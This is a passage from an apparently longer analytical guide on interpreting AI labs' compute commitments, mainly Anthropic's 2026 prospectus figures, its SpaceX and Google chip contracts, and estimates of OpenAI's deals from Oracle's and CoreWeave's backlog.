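
The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion. Zinner, who used the October version, said the Microsoft contract ends in May 2033, while Sean, who used the amendment, said June. Anthropic may have changed the date, or either Zinner or Sean may have misread it, but both gave the same minimum.

Payments probably start below these averages and rise later. The averages total about $34 billion a year for the three cloud companies alone, but according to Cape Fear Advisors, the table shows $29.2 billion for all purchase commitments in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. Part of the difference could be money that Anthropic promised Google in October, after the date of the accounts.

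If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of compute from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe a $20 billion shortfall payment, before any adjustments. The Microsoft minimum also applies regardless of use.

The prospectus summary does not specify when the parties measure a shortfall. Suppose the Amazon minimum were a flat $11 billion a year, and Anthropic spent $8 billion in 2028 and $14 billion in 2029. Anthropic would pay an extra $3 billion for 2028 if the parties settled every year, but nothing extra if they settled only at the end of the contract, because its 2029 spending would make up the shortfall. An investor estimating the effect of one bad year would need the contract itself to find out which method applies.

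Anthropic can terminate these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Falling demand, a cheaper offer or a better chip from a competitor wouldn't release it. If Microsoft failed to deliver a tenth of the contracted capacity, Anthropic could cancel that tenth, and its commitment would drop by about $4.5 billion if the minimum fell in proportion.

The filed minimums also help check earlier reports. AP's *AI startup Anthropic commits $100 billion to Amazon's AWS* (April 2026) gave a figure slightly below the filed minimum, if both refer to the same contract. An earlier report that Zinner had cited put Anthropic's Google commitment at $200 billion over five years, far above the $114.5 billion over about seven years in the October prospectus. Zinner did not call that report wrong, because the two figures may cover different agreements.

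In a May statement about a funding round, Anthropic (2026) said the Amazon agreement was for "up to five gigawatts of new capacity". If the $110 billion minimum paid for all five gigawatts over ten years, a gigawatt would cost only $2.2 billion a year, compared with Amodei's rough estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than that, and the capacity will arrive in stages, but those reasons alone probably don't explain such a wide gap. At Amodei's prices, the minimum would pay for roughly 0.7 to 1.1 gigawatts, so most of the announced capacity is probably optional or depends on further spending.

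The table leaves out some large amounts. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for the additional Google chips due between 2028 and 2031, but excludes that estimate because the payments depend on later events. The table also omits compute that Anthropic has already used. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill for the quarter. It told investors that this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity under long-term contracts, but didn't name the supplier. When demand exceeds a lab's plans, as it did in 2026, long-term commitments can be a poor guide to the lab's spending in a given quarter.

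Anthropic reported on 10 November that its purchase commitments and leases totalled $900.9 billion, with half payable before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest by 2045, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) rounded this to $900 billion and described it as spending that the deals required, although some of the deals are conditional or allow early exit.

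### Leases and power

The commitments table leaves out most of Anthropic's payments for the coming year. It shows $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026 and $29.2 billion for 2027, which comes to about $27 billion for the 12 months after 30 September if the 2027 payments are spread evenly. In the same amendment, Anthropic put its total payments for those 12 months at $69.8 billion. Much of the difference comes from leases that had not yet commenced and contracts signed after the accounts closed.

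Anthropic's commitments under leases that had not yet started grew even faster than its purchase commitments, from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to about $321.4 billion on 30 June 2026. These leases start between 2026 and 2028. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, so an analyst who judged its plans by capital spending, the usual measure for a company that builds data centres, would have missed nearly all of those plans.

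Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom total $161.2 billion, Rijo reported. They run for five years, so the rent is roughly $32 billion a year once all the equipment is in use. That is almost as much as the combined annual average of the three cloud minimums. Because Anthropic can pay part of the rent with notes, the rent due and the cash paid may differ for years. Some of the leases may also date from after 30 June, which would exclude them from the $321.4 billion.

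The longest commitments are for power. Some of Anthropic's agreements for dedicated power and data centres have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise each year. Global Data Center Hub found that these agreements include take-or-pay payments for compute. Anthropic also pays for fuel at cost, with no cap, and some of the planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators.

An annual increase adds up over such a long period. If the payments rose by 2% a year, a bill of $100 million in the first year would be about $146 million in the twentieth, and the total would be $2.4 billion instead of $2 billion.

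The missing cap on fuel costs is probably less serious than it sounds. If gas rose by $5 per million British thermal units, each gigawatt of gas generation running all year at typical efficiency would cost about $300 million to $400 million more, which is 2% to 4% of Amodei's estimate of the annual cost of a gigawatt of compute. The length of the agreements is a larger risk. With a 20-year power contract and a five-year chip lease, Anthropic could stop renting chips for a site after five years and still owe 15 years of payments for the site and its power.

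The cost of two other promises is harder to estimate. Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a US data-centre company's contract to buy power. It would normally have to pay only if that company didn't. It has also publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres, including the cost of new grid infrastructure. How much that costs will depend partly on how anyone proves that a particular data centre raised prices.

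### Later events

Accounts describe a company's position on a single date. If the company signs an important contract after that date but before it issues the accounts, it describes the contract in a subsequent-events note near the end. For a fast-growing lab, this note can matter as much as the main tables. In the October prospectus, Anthropic disclosed about $245 billion of further minimum obligations from agreements it had signed or amended after 30 June, nearly as much as all its purchase commitments on that date.

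When Anthropic moved the date of the accounts to 30 September, contracts from July, August and September moved from the note on later events into the ordinary commitments and lease figures. The new note covered later events up to 2 November. Adding the $245 billion from the first version to the September totals would therefore count many of the same contracts twice. A large increase in the main figures between the two versions doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic signed anything new that week.

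Anthropic (2026) closed its share offering on 20 November, so it won't normally amend this prospectus again. It will report new contracts on Form 8-K if they qualify. The next full set of figures should come in its first annual report, due by the end of March 2027.

### Exhibits

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the first version, and Rijo listed 32 of them by kind.

| Kind of exhibit | Number | What it adds about compute |
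|---|---|---|
| Charter documents and bylaws | 5 | Nothing |
| Share certificate and investors' rights agreement | 2 | Nothing on compute contracts |
| Financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google | 5 | Conditions that link financing to compute or revenue |
| Material contracts | 14 | One chip lease and a general credit agreement |
| Letter from the former auditor | 1 | Nothing |
| List of subsidiaries | 1 | Company names to look for in other records |
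| Auditors' consents | 2 | Nothing |
| Trust and founder agreements | 2 | Nothing |
| Not described | 1 | Unknown |

The main cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft do not appear to be among the exhibits Anthropic filed. Companies number their material contracts from 10.1 upward, and Anthropic's run from 10.1 to 10.14. Apart from the chip lease and the credit agreement, these cover indemnities for directors and officers, employee share plans, severance, directors' pay, donation matching, two office leases, voting rights over shares held by two charities, and a stockholders' agreement. Amazon and Google appear in the financing agreements, but those concern loans and shares. Anthropic refiled four exhibits, including its certificate of incorporation, with the 2 November amendment. Before saying that a contract is missing, a reader should also check the exhibit lists of every later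 version.

The best public source for $276.2 billion of minimum commitments is Anthropic's own summary. Outsiders can read a lease for Anthropic's offices in full or nearly in full, but not the Google contract, which is worth at least $121.3 billion.

Anthropic evidently treated the cloud contracts as ordinary business contracts, which US rules generally allow a company to keep private. Two exceptions could apply, one of which covers contracts with shareholders named in the filing. Anthropic names Amazon and Google as investors. It might answer that the exception is limited to holders in its formal ownership table, which deals with voting stock, while Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares, but the rule doesn't make that distinction.

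The other exception covers contracts on which the business substantially depends. Anthropic describes its compute as one interchangeable pool, which suggests that it doesn't depend on any single contract. But it also says it has too little compute for its customers, and a company that is already short can't easily replace a large supplier. The SEC's letters to Anthropic, once public, may show whether SEC staff raised the question.

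Anthropic also redacted large parts of the commercial agreements that it did file. Rijo found that the missing details include:

- The price of each pod of chips.
- The revenue targets that Anthropic has to meet to receive some of Google's financing. Anthropic told investors that it has historically exceeded them, but outsiders can't tell by how much.
- The capacity units that determine when Amazon's financing becomes available. These would show how much compute the two companies expect Amazon to deliver at each stage.
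- Several of the prices at which financing converts into shares.

The chip price is the hardest of these to call immaterial to investors. Anthropic's compute bill was 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, and a reasonable investor might well want to know whether it was paying more than its competitors. Anthropic could respond that investors have the total cost, and that publishing unit prices would weaken its position in negotiations with other suppliers.

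Some useful terms remain visible. Broadcom's notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and Anthropic can use them only to pay its chip rent, not to raise cash.

A supplier can also be missing from the prospectus. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which runs a worldwide network of servers, but the 10 November version of the prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. Cape Fear Advisors found the agreement in Akamai's filings. The amount is little more than 1% of Anthropic's total commitments, so Anthropic could reasonably have decided that investors didn't need the name. Still, this means that searching a lab's prospectus can't rule out a contract, even one worth more than $10 billion.

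### Labs inside larger companies

Readers can't do this for Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab or xAI, because the company that publishes accounts is much larger than the lab. Group accounts also cancel out payments between companies in the same group. If Google DeepMind paid Google Cloud $10 billion for compute, neither the cost nor the income would appear in Alphabet's consolidated totals. The lab might have a detailed internal budget but no contract with an outside supplier, and so no minimum commitment to report.

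SpaceX's 2026 prospectus is much more useful for learning how much computing capacity SpaceX sells than how much xAI uses. It said SpaceX was renting Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the Colossus and Colossus II data centres. SpaceX told SEC staff that if the agreements ended, it could easily move this capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Counting every chip at those sites as xAI's would overstate what it has for training, because Anthropic was renting a large share. Subtracting Anthropic's chips gives only an upper limit for xAI, because other customers may rent some of the rest.

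Neither Alphabet nor Meta separately reports the compute that its AI lab uses. Alphabet divides its business into Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures, and reports much of the shared cost of developing its general AI models outside these segments, together with other central costs. Meta reports one segment for its apps and another, Reality Labs, for headsets and smart glasses.

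Both companies publish group totals for purchase commitments and future leases. Those totals include servers and buildings for search, advertising, video and social networks, and Alphabet's also include capacity for cloud customers such as Anthropic. An outsider can use the totals as an upper limit on what each group has contracted to spend on its lab, but the true figure could be far lower. A jump in the total after a group announces an AI data centre is somewhat better evidence, provided no other large project began in the same quarter.

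The Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, are closer to Anthropic's position because AI models are their main business. Hong Kong prospectuses normally give the same supplier percentages as annual reports, but for the previous few years. A reader can multiply those percentages by the total cost of purchases to get the amounts spent. These amounts cover everything the supplier sold to the lab, which may include more than compute, and they show past purchases, not what the lab has promised to buy.

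## Work out how much of a headline figure is owed

Anthropic's $900.9 billion total includes money it must pay even if it never uses the compute, and money it will owe only if a supplier can borrow enough to build. Most headline figures combine commitments like these. An outsider can separate many of them by doing some arithmetic and reading a few words closely.

### Four classes of amount

An amount in a compute agreement can be:

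- Firm. The lab owes it regardless of use.
- Cancellable. The lab owes it unless one side ends the contract.
- Conditional. The lab owes it only if something else happens first, such as the supplier finding a building.
- Estimated. It is a forecast or a plan, and no contract obliges the lab to pay that amount.

To sort a figure:

1. Note its date, the period it covers and the two parties. If it comes from a filing, note which version.
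2. Check whether a signed contract requires the lab to pay. If there isn't one, the amount is estimated.
3. Look for anything that has to happen before the lab owes the money. The amount that depends on it is conditional.
4. Find the earliest date on which either side can leave without the other having broken the contract. Payments after that date are cancellable.
5. Treat whatever is left as firm.

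One contract can contain several classes, so it's better to sort the money than the contracts.

The third step takes judgment, because nearly every compute contract depends on delivery to some extent. Sean points out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft will collect their minimums only as they deliver capacity. Those minimums are still firm, because Anthropic can't avoid them by using less or changing its mind. An amount is conditional if the supplier could fail to deliver without breaking the contract, or if the price depends on events after signing.

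| Class | Typical words in a filing | Typical words in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | "regardless of actual usage", "non-cancelable", "minimum", "take-or-pay", "true-up" | "has committed to spend at least" |
| Cancellable | "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice" | "over three years", "through 2029", often without the exit terms |
| Conditional | "subject to", "contingent", "best efforts", "upon delivery and acceptance" | "in phases", "as capacity comes online" |
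| Estimated | "we estimate", "we expect", "we may" | "plans to", "letter of intent", "could be worth" |

A true-up is another name for a shortfall payment.

"Up to" can describe any class of amount except firm. "At least" usually marks a firm amount in a filing, but reporters also use it for totals that include ceilings. "Commitment" doesn't show that an amount is firm, because companies also use it for conditional and cancellable amounts. The meaning of "non-cancelable" depends on the words around it. If the agreement can be cancelled only for a serious breach by the supplier, the amount is firm. If the filing refers to an "initial non-cancelable period", only the payments for that period and any notice period are firm.

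每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese summary of the October filing, lists three contracts that are mainly conditional. Anthropic will pay Nscale up to about $44.6 billion by 2033 and Lambda about $41.3 billion by 2034, but both sets of fees start only when Anthropic has received and accepted the capacity. Both suppliers also still need to secure financing or a building. The third contract, with AMD, would cost more than $20 billion if Anthropic bought all the capacity, but some of its terms are not yet settled.

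It is harder to say how much of Broadcom's $161.2 billion of rent is owed. Some of the equipment came into use in 2026, and more should follow from 2027. A cautious reader would count the rent on equipment already in use as firm and wait for delivery before counting the rest.

### The SpaceX contracts

Anthropic signed and amended several agreements with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, between May and October 2026. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based compute over terms that extend into 2029, and expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceXAI had delivered all the compute. The initial non-cancelable period ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March for the other. After that, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

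If Anthropic pays the full rate from 1 December and both agreements run to the end of June, it pays for seven months. That comes to $21.7 billion, or 18% of the $120.5 billion.

Seven months is close to the longest Anthropic could have to stay. Cape Fear Advisors read the filing as allowing notice only after each initial period ends. On that reading, the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May, assuming the periods end at the start of January and March. If they end on the last day of those months, the exits move to about 1 May and 29 June.

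The filing doesn't divide the monthly fee between the two agreements. The table gives the cost under an equal split, and the range if nearly all of the fee belongs to one agreement or the other.

| Assumption about notice | Months paid under each agreement | Cost from 1 December, equal split | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agreements run to the end of June 2027 | 7 and 7 | $21.7bn | $21.7bn |
| Initial periods end late in the month, notice at once | 5 and 7 | $18.6bn | $15.5bn to $21.7bn |
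| Initial periods end early in the month, notice at once | 4 and 6 | $15.5bn | $12.4bn to $18.6bn |
| Notice in early December 2026, if the contracts allow it | 3 and 4 | $10.9bn | $9.3bn to $12.4bn |

The last row relies on a different reading of the clause. The contracts may let Anthropic give notice during an initial period, as long as the agreement doesn't end before that period does. Readers would need the unpublished contracts to check this reading.

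Each month that passes without either company giving notice adds another $3.1 billion. A total counted from 30 September, the date of Anthropic's latest accounts, also includes the fees for October and November, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. If each month's fee was between the old rate of $1.25 billion and the new rate of $3.1 billion, the two months add $2.5 billion to $6.2 billion.

All these calculations assume that there is no exit fee. SpaceX told the SEC in June that either side could use its exit right "without adverse contractual consequences", but the companies have since amended the agreements and may have added a fee.

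SpaceX can leave too, so Anthropic can't rely on having the compute after mid-2027. According to Quartz (2026), Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had not committed to a multi-year lease of its Colossus data centre, though it might end up leasing it for that long. A researcher who assumes that Anthropic will have these chips until 2029 is also assuming that both companies will want to continue.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) took its headline figure from SpaceX's May prospectus, which gave a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. By September the ceiling had risen to $84.5 billion in a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters reporting. A month later the ceiling was $120.5 billion.

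| | SpaceX prospectus, May and June 2026 | Anthropic prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25bn | about $3.1bn |
| Ceiling | about $45bn | $120.5bn |
| Firm amount | up to about $7.5bn | up to about $21.7bn from December |
| Firm share of the ceiling | 17% | 18% |

Anthropic's firm obligation therefore grew by about the same percentage as the headline ceiling. In dollars, the ceiling rose by about $75 billion and the firm obligation by about $14 billion.

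Even the ceiling may be higher than Anthropic could spend. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's spending would not reach the $120.5 billion ceiling until sometime between late July and early December 2029. If the agreements still end in May 2029, as under the earlier terms, between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion would go unspent. But the companies may have moved the end date.

### The additional Google chips

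Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more compute based on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. A contract exists, but the price is an estimate and the obligation to pay depends on later events.

The $125 billion estimate is not in the commitments table, which suggests that the contract has no large fixed minimum. If it had one, Anthropic would normally have had to include at least that minimum. Anthropic therefore probably owes little or nothing under the contract so far, but it would be a serious mistake to leave the $125 billion out of a forecast of its compute in 2030.

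The money won't necessarily all go to Google. Zinner noted that Google is only one of the companies supplying this capacity.

The November amendment also contained a larger estimate that is easy to confuse with this one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under all its compute arrangements without fixed dollar amounts. That range probably includes the Google chip estimate, which was still $125 billion to $150 billion in the same amendment, so adding the two would count the Google chips twice. The remaining $25 billion or so would be for other contracts, and the AMD agreement could account for most of it.

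### Why the published totals differ

Between late September and mid-November 2026, news outlets published at least six totals for Anthropic's compute.

| Total | Version of the prospectus | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $518bn | Confidential draft, September | Spending with six partners over a decade |
| $750bn | Confidential draft, October | Cloud contracts, chip leases and deals still under negotiation |
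| $269bn | 26 October | Minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $475bn | 26 October | Those minimums, the SpaceX ceiling, Nscale and Lambda |
| $567bn | 26 October | $417bn of agreements and the top of the Google chip estimate |
| $900.9bn | 10 November | All purchase commitments and leases, without the Google chip estimate |

Only the $269 billion total consists entirely of firm amounts. It became $276.2 billion a week later.

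*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, published by KSL, carried a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend "at least" $518 billion, mostly under deals it couldn't cancel. The partners included SpaceX. If Reuters counted the SpaceX contracts at their $84.5 billion ceiling, Anthropic could spend less than the reported minimum, because about a sixth of that figure is the most those contracts could cost.

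Kahn gave the $475 billion total without showing the sum, but the listed contracts add up to about that much. The three minimums and the SpaceX ceiling come to $389.9 billion, and Nscale ($44.6 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion) bring the total to $475.8 billion. Kahn described the total as "at least" $475 billion, although it combines firm, cancellable and conditional amounts. If SpaceX left in mid-2027 and neither Nscale nor Lambda delivered, Anthropic would owe closer to $300 billion under these contracts.

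The $567 billion total is the top of Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion, which adds the Google chip estimate to $417 billion of other agreements. Forlini wrote that Anthropic signed those other agreements on 31 December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts, which show only about $105 billion of purchase commitments and leases not yet commenced on that date. The $417 billion more likely covers agreements that Anthropic signed after 31 December, since the notes to annual accounts often list later contracts.

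Parekh's version of the $750 billion total came from press reports on the October draft. It combined about $450 billion of cloud contracts, more than $160 billion of chip leases, and as much as $150 billion for deals that Anthropic was still negotiating. Anthropic did not yet owe the last amount. It may have been for the Google chip purchase, which is about the same size, but the reports Parekh summarised didn't identify the deals.

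The draft also gave lower minimums, $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft, than the version published days later, which gave $114.5 billion and $44.9 billion. So even the firm amounts a reporter could cite depended on which version they had seen. Kahn repeated the $750 billion figure on 26 October and explained it as the cloud purchases plus chip leases. But adding the Broadcom leases to Kahn's cloud total gives $637 billion, which leaves $113 billion unexplained.

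The $900.9 billion total is much larger mainly because it includes power agreements, contracts with smaller suppliers, and leases for buildings and equipment. It also includes contracts that Anthropic signed after 30 September. It already contains most of what the smaller totals counted, so adding it to any of them would result in double counting.

### How much of the largest total is firm

On 2 November, when the total was still $895.4 billion, Anthropic said that about $213.8 billion of it came from arrangements that it or a supplier could terminate, or that depended on financing, facilities or regulatory approval. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) cautioned that this didn't mean the whole amount was automatically open to cancellation.

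Subtracting the cancellable $213.8 billion leaves $681.6 billion, but some of that is probably cancellable too. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic expected only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion to fall due by 30 September 2027. If neither side cancelled the SpaceX contracts, payments between the earliest possible exits and that date would total at least $9 billion. The $213.8 billion therefore can't include all of Anthropic's cancellable SpaceX payments, and may include none of them.

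Anthropic may have included the SpaceX contracts elsewhere in the total at their full ceiling of $120.5 billion. About $9 billion to $22 billion of that covers the months before December, and up to $21.7 billion is firm after that. The remaining $77 billion to $90 billion would be cancellable, which would reduce the firm part of the $895.4 billion to about $600 billion. If Anthropic instead counted only the months before it can cancel, the firm part could be close to $680 billion.

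That range is still a rough upper estimate, because it treats all the remaining leases as firm although some of the landlords haven't handed over the buildings yet. Calling the whole total "owed" therefore probably overstates the firm amount by at least $200 billion.

### When the money falls due

EconoTimes reported that the 10 November amendment put $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion in the period to the end of 2030. That total includes the first 12 months, so subtracting the $70.7 billion leaves $380.9 billion for October 2027 to the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion falls between 2031 and 2045.

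| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | about $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449.3bn | about $30bn |

Anthropic's compute payments are heaviest between late 2027 and 2030, when they would average 1.7 times its current revenue. That revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Anthropic will need to grow quickly to afford the payments unless some of the conditional contracts fall through.

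The first year is much less of a problem, because at the end of September Anthropic had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, by Sean's count, roughly twice what falls due in the following 12 months. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its expectations, so that it can still meet its obligations. The schedule doesn't show what growth rate that case now assumes.

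The $900.9 billion also combines payments that are almost 20 years apart. A payment of $1 billion in 2045 is worth about $280 million in 2026 at a 7% discount rate. Two labs' commitments are therefore comparable only if they cover similar periods. A lab that owes $300 billion over five years bears a much heavier burden than one that owes the same amount over 20.

The change from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion fits the same pattern. Of the extra $5.5 billion, $4.1 billion falls before the end of 2030, but only $0.9 billion of that is due in the first 12 months.

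### Testing the $200 billion Google report

The same procedure works on press reports published before a filing. For example, one report put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years, while the October prospectus gives a minimum of $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years.

The yearly averages are even further apart than the totals. The report implies $40 billion a year, while the filed minimum averages about $15.6 billion. This gap alone doesn't show that the report was wrong.

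But the filing gives only a minimum, so Anthropic could owe Google at least $114.5 billion and still expect to spend $200 billion. The reporter's source may also have been describing several agreements, or an earlier version of one.

One combination of Anthropic's contracts comes close to $200 billion, but this is weak evidence for the report. Anthropic has so many large contracts that a reader could match almost any total by choosing which ones to add. In this case, five years of the minimum at an even rate would be about $78 billion, leaving $122 billion. The additional TPU purchase, worth $125 billion to $150 billion, could fill that gap if nearly all the money went to Google within the same five years.

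To confirm the report, an outsider would need a document showing that Anthropic's agreements with Google total about $200 billion over five years. To refute it, they would need a ceiling below that amount or a statement that the filed contract is the only one. The filing contains neither, and the increase in the minimum to $121.3 billion on 2 November doesn't settle the matter.

The filing contradicts only the narrower claim that the contract it describes has a $200 billion minimum. Anyone who uses the $200 billion figure should therefore attribute it to the press report and not call it a minimum.

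## Use the suppliers' filings when the lab publishes no accounts

OpenAI's draft prospectus was still confidential in early December 2026, so outsiders can't look up its minimum commitments as they can for Anthropic. But most of OpenAI's large suppliers are listed companies. Their accounts include what OpenAI has promised to pay, usually within a total for all customers, so outsiders have to work out OpenAI's share.

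### OpenAI's known agreements

OpenAI announced most of its large agreements between March 2025 and January 2026. The table gives the terms as the companies or the press first made them public. CoreWeave rents out AI chips, and Cerebras makes very large chips for running AI models.

| Supplier | First public | Amount | Length | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March, May and September 2025 | up to $22.4bn in three contracts | first to October 2030, second to April 2029 | not given | Filings |
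| Oracle | July 2025 | over $300bn | about five years | 4.5 GW | OpenAI announcements |
| Nvidia | September 2025 | no purchase price; Nvidia to invest up to $100bn | not given | at least 10 GW | Announcement of a letter of intent |
| AMD | October 2025 | not given | several years from late 2026 | 6 GW | Filing and announcement |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | not given | late 2026 to end of 2029 | 10 GW | Announcement of a term sheet |
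| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250bn | not given | not given | Announcement |
| Amazon | November 2025 | $38bn | seven years | not given | Announcement |
| Cerebras | January 2026 | more than $10bn | to 2028 | 0.75 GW | Announcement; amount from press reports |

Reuters also reported in June 2025 that OpenAI would rent capacity from Google, but gave no amount.

The amounts in the table add up to about $620 billion, excluding the AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia chips, for which nobody published a price. The capacities add up to about 31 gigawatts, but that sum counts some capacity twice. For example, Oracle is installing Nvidia's newest chips for OpenAI at its Shackelford campus in Texas, and those chips could count toward both Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts and Nvidia's 10.

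At least two of the deals have changed since. In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon added $100 billion over eight years to their $38 billion agreement. Sherwood News reported that Nvidia's planned investment of up to $100 billion never came about, but that Nvidia did put $30 billion into OpenAI. It also described a possible new data-centre project involving Nvidia and SoftBank. The original Nvidia plan was a letter of intent, which usually commits neither side to much, and Nvidia had warned investors in late 2025 that it might never sign a final contract. The companies replaced that plan, so estimates of OpenAI's resources that still include Nvidia's $100 billion are out of date.

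For the other rows, the supplier's latest quarterly report is the place to check whether the terms still hold.

Only CoreWeave and AMD put their OpenAI terms in filings when the deals became public. CoreWeave is small enough that each contract is material. It described the first, for up to $11.9 billion, in its listing prospectus, and reported the next two, for up to $4 billion and up to $6.5 billion, after it listed.

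AMD's current report of October 2025 gave no price for the chips, but it disclosed that AMD is rewarding OpenAI for buying them with a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first part when it deploys the first gigawatt and the rest as its purchases approach six gigawatts, provided AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The last target is $600, at which all the shares would be worth $96 billion.

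So OpenAI has a strong reason to buy all six gigawatts, but the warrant by itself doesn't oblige it to. Outsiders can use the warrant to follow the deal, because AMD has to account for the shares when OpenAI earns part of it. That accounting should confirm that OpenAI has deployed at least the first gigawatt.

### How to infer a contract from backlog

A large cloud company may never report a contract with a lab separately, but the contract still enters its backlog. An outsider can estimate the contract's size in five steps:

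1. Find the supplier's backlog at the end of each quarter and calculate the change.
2. Add the quarter's revenue to get the most that new contracts could have added. Backlog falls as the supplier earns revenue from it, so the change alone usually understates new business.
3. Look for any customers that the supplier credits with the increase, or for a share that it attributes to one customer.
4. Compare the years in which the supplier expects to earn the revenue with the reported length of the contract.
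5. Check the note on customers above 10% of revenue, which limits how much of the contract the supplier can already have delivered.

The method works best when one contract is much larger than everything else the supplier signed that quarter. CoreWeave's backlog rose from $30.1 billion to $55.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but its $6.5 billion contract with OpenAI made up only about a quarter of the increase. CoreWeave also signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion with Meta that quarter.

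### Oracle's $664 billion

Oracle's backlog grew almost fivefold in 15 months.

| Date | Backlog | Change in the quarter | Oracle's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | $138bn | | |
| 31 August 2025 | $455bn | +$317bn | Four contracts with three customers |
| 30 November 2025 | $523bn | +$68bn | Meta, Nvidia and others |
| 28 February 2026 | $553bn | +$29bn | Mostly large AI contracts |
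| 31 May 2026 | $638bn | +$85bn | Mostly large AI contracts |
| 31 August 2026 | $664bn | +$26bn | More than $30bn of new AI contracts |

The last row shows why the second step is necessary. Oracle (2026) signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in the quarter to August 2026, but its backlog rose by only $26 billion. It also earned $19.3 billion of revenue, some of it from contracts already in the backlog. If all of that revenue came from the backlog, new business of every kind added about $45 billion.

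The OpenAI contract is almost certainly in the first jump. New contracts added between $317 billion and $332 billion in that quarter. The lower figure is the increase itself, and the upper figure adds Oracle's revenue of $14.9 billion. No later quarter added enough to include a firm $300 billion contract.

This also suggests that the contract was signed by 31 August 2025, when Oracle's quarter ended. Briefly's *Oracle insists its $300B contract with OpenAI is on schedule*, a repost of a news report, puts the signing in September, but a firm contract signed then would have entered the next quarter's figure. That figure rose by only $68 billion, and Oracle (2025) credited the rise to Meta, Nvidia and others. September is probably when the press learned the amount.

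A filing from June 2025 supports an earlier date. In it, Oracle reported that it had signed a cloud contract expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028, which begins in June 2027. Oracle didn't name the customer, but it and OpenAI announced their 4.5-gigawatt agreement the following month. A total of $300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year, twice the filing's $30 billion. Either the companies enlarged the contract over the summer or the payments rise steeply after the first year.

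Backlog also gives some indication of how firm the contract is, because it mostly excludes contracts that either side can leave on short notice. Oracle's increase of $317 billion is therefore good evidence that its customers accepted very large obligations they can't easily escape.

It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's share is $300 billion. In September 2025 Oracle attributed the jump to three customers but did not say how much each contributed. On the *ORCL Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, named OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and AMD among the companies that had signed significant contracts. If OpenAI's contract added $300 billion, the other two customers and all of Oracle's remaining business added only $17 billion to $32 billion. That is possible, but OpenAI could also have committed to a firm minimum of $250 billion, with an option for the rest.

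At $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts, OpenAI would pay about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt, within the range of $10 billion to $15 billion that Amodei estimated. The reported $300 billion therefore looks like the price of all the capacity for the full term. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon comes to only $2.2 billion per gigawatt.

### When Oracle expects the money

Oracle reports the percentage of its backlog that it expects to earn as revenue in each period. The dollar amounts below are those percentages multiplied by the total backlog.

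| Expected revenue | Oracle, 31 August 2025 | Oracle, 31 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 10%, $46bn | 12%, $77bn |
| Months 13 to 36 | 25%, $114bn | 34%, $217bn |
| Months 37 to 60 | 34%, $155bn | 34%, $217bn |
| Later | 31%, $141bn | 20%, $128bn |
| Total | $455bn | $638bn |

The May column comes from Oracle's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). Each percentage is rounded to a whole number, so the $77 billion could be anywhere from about $73 billion to $80 billion.

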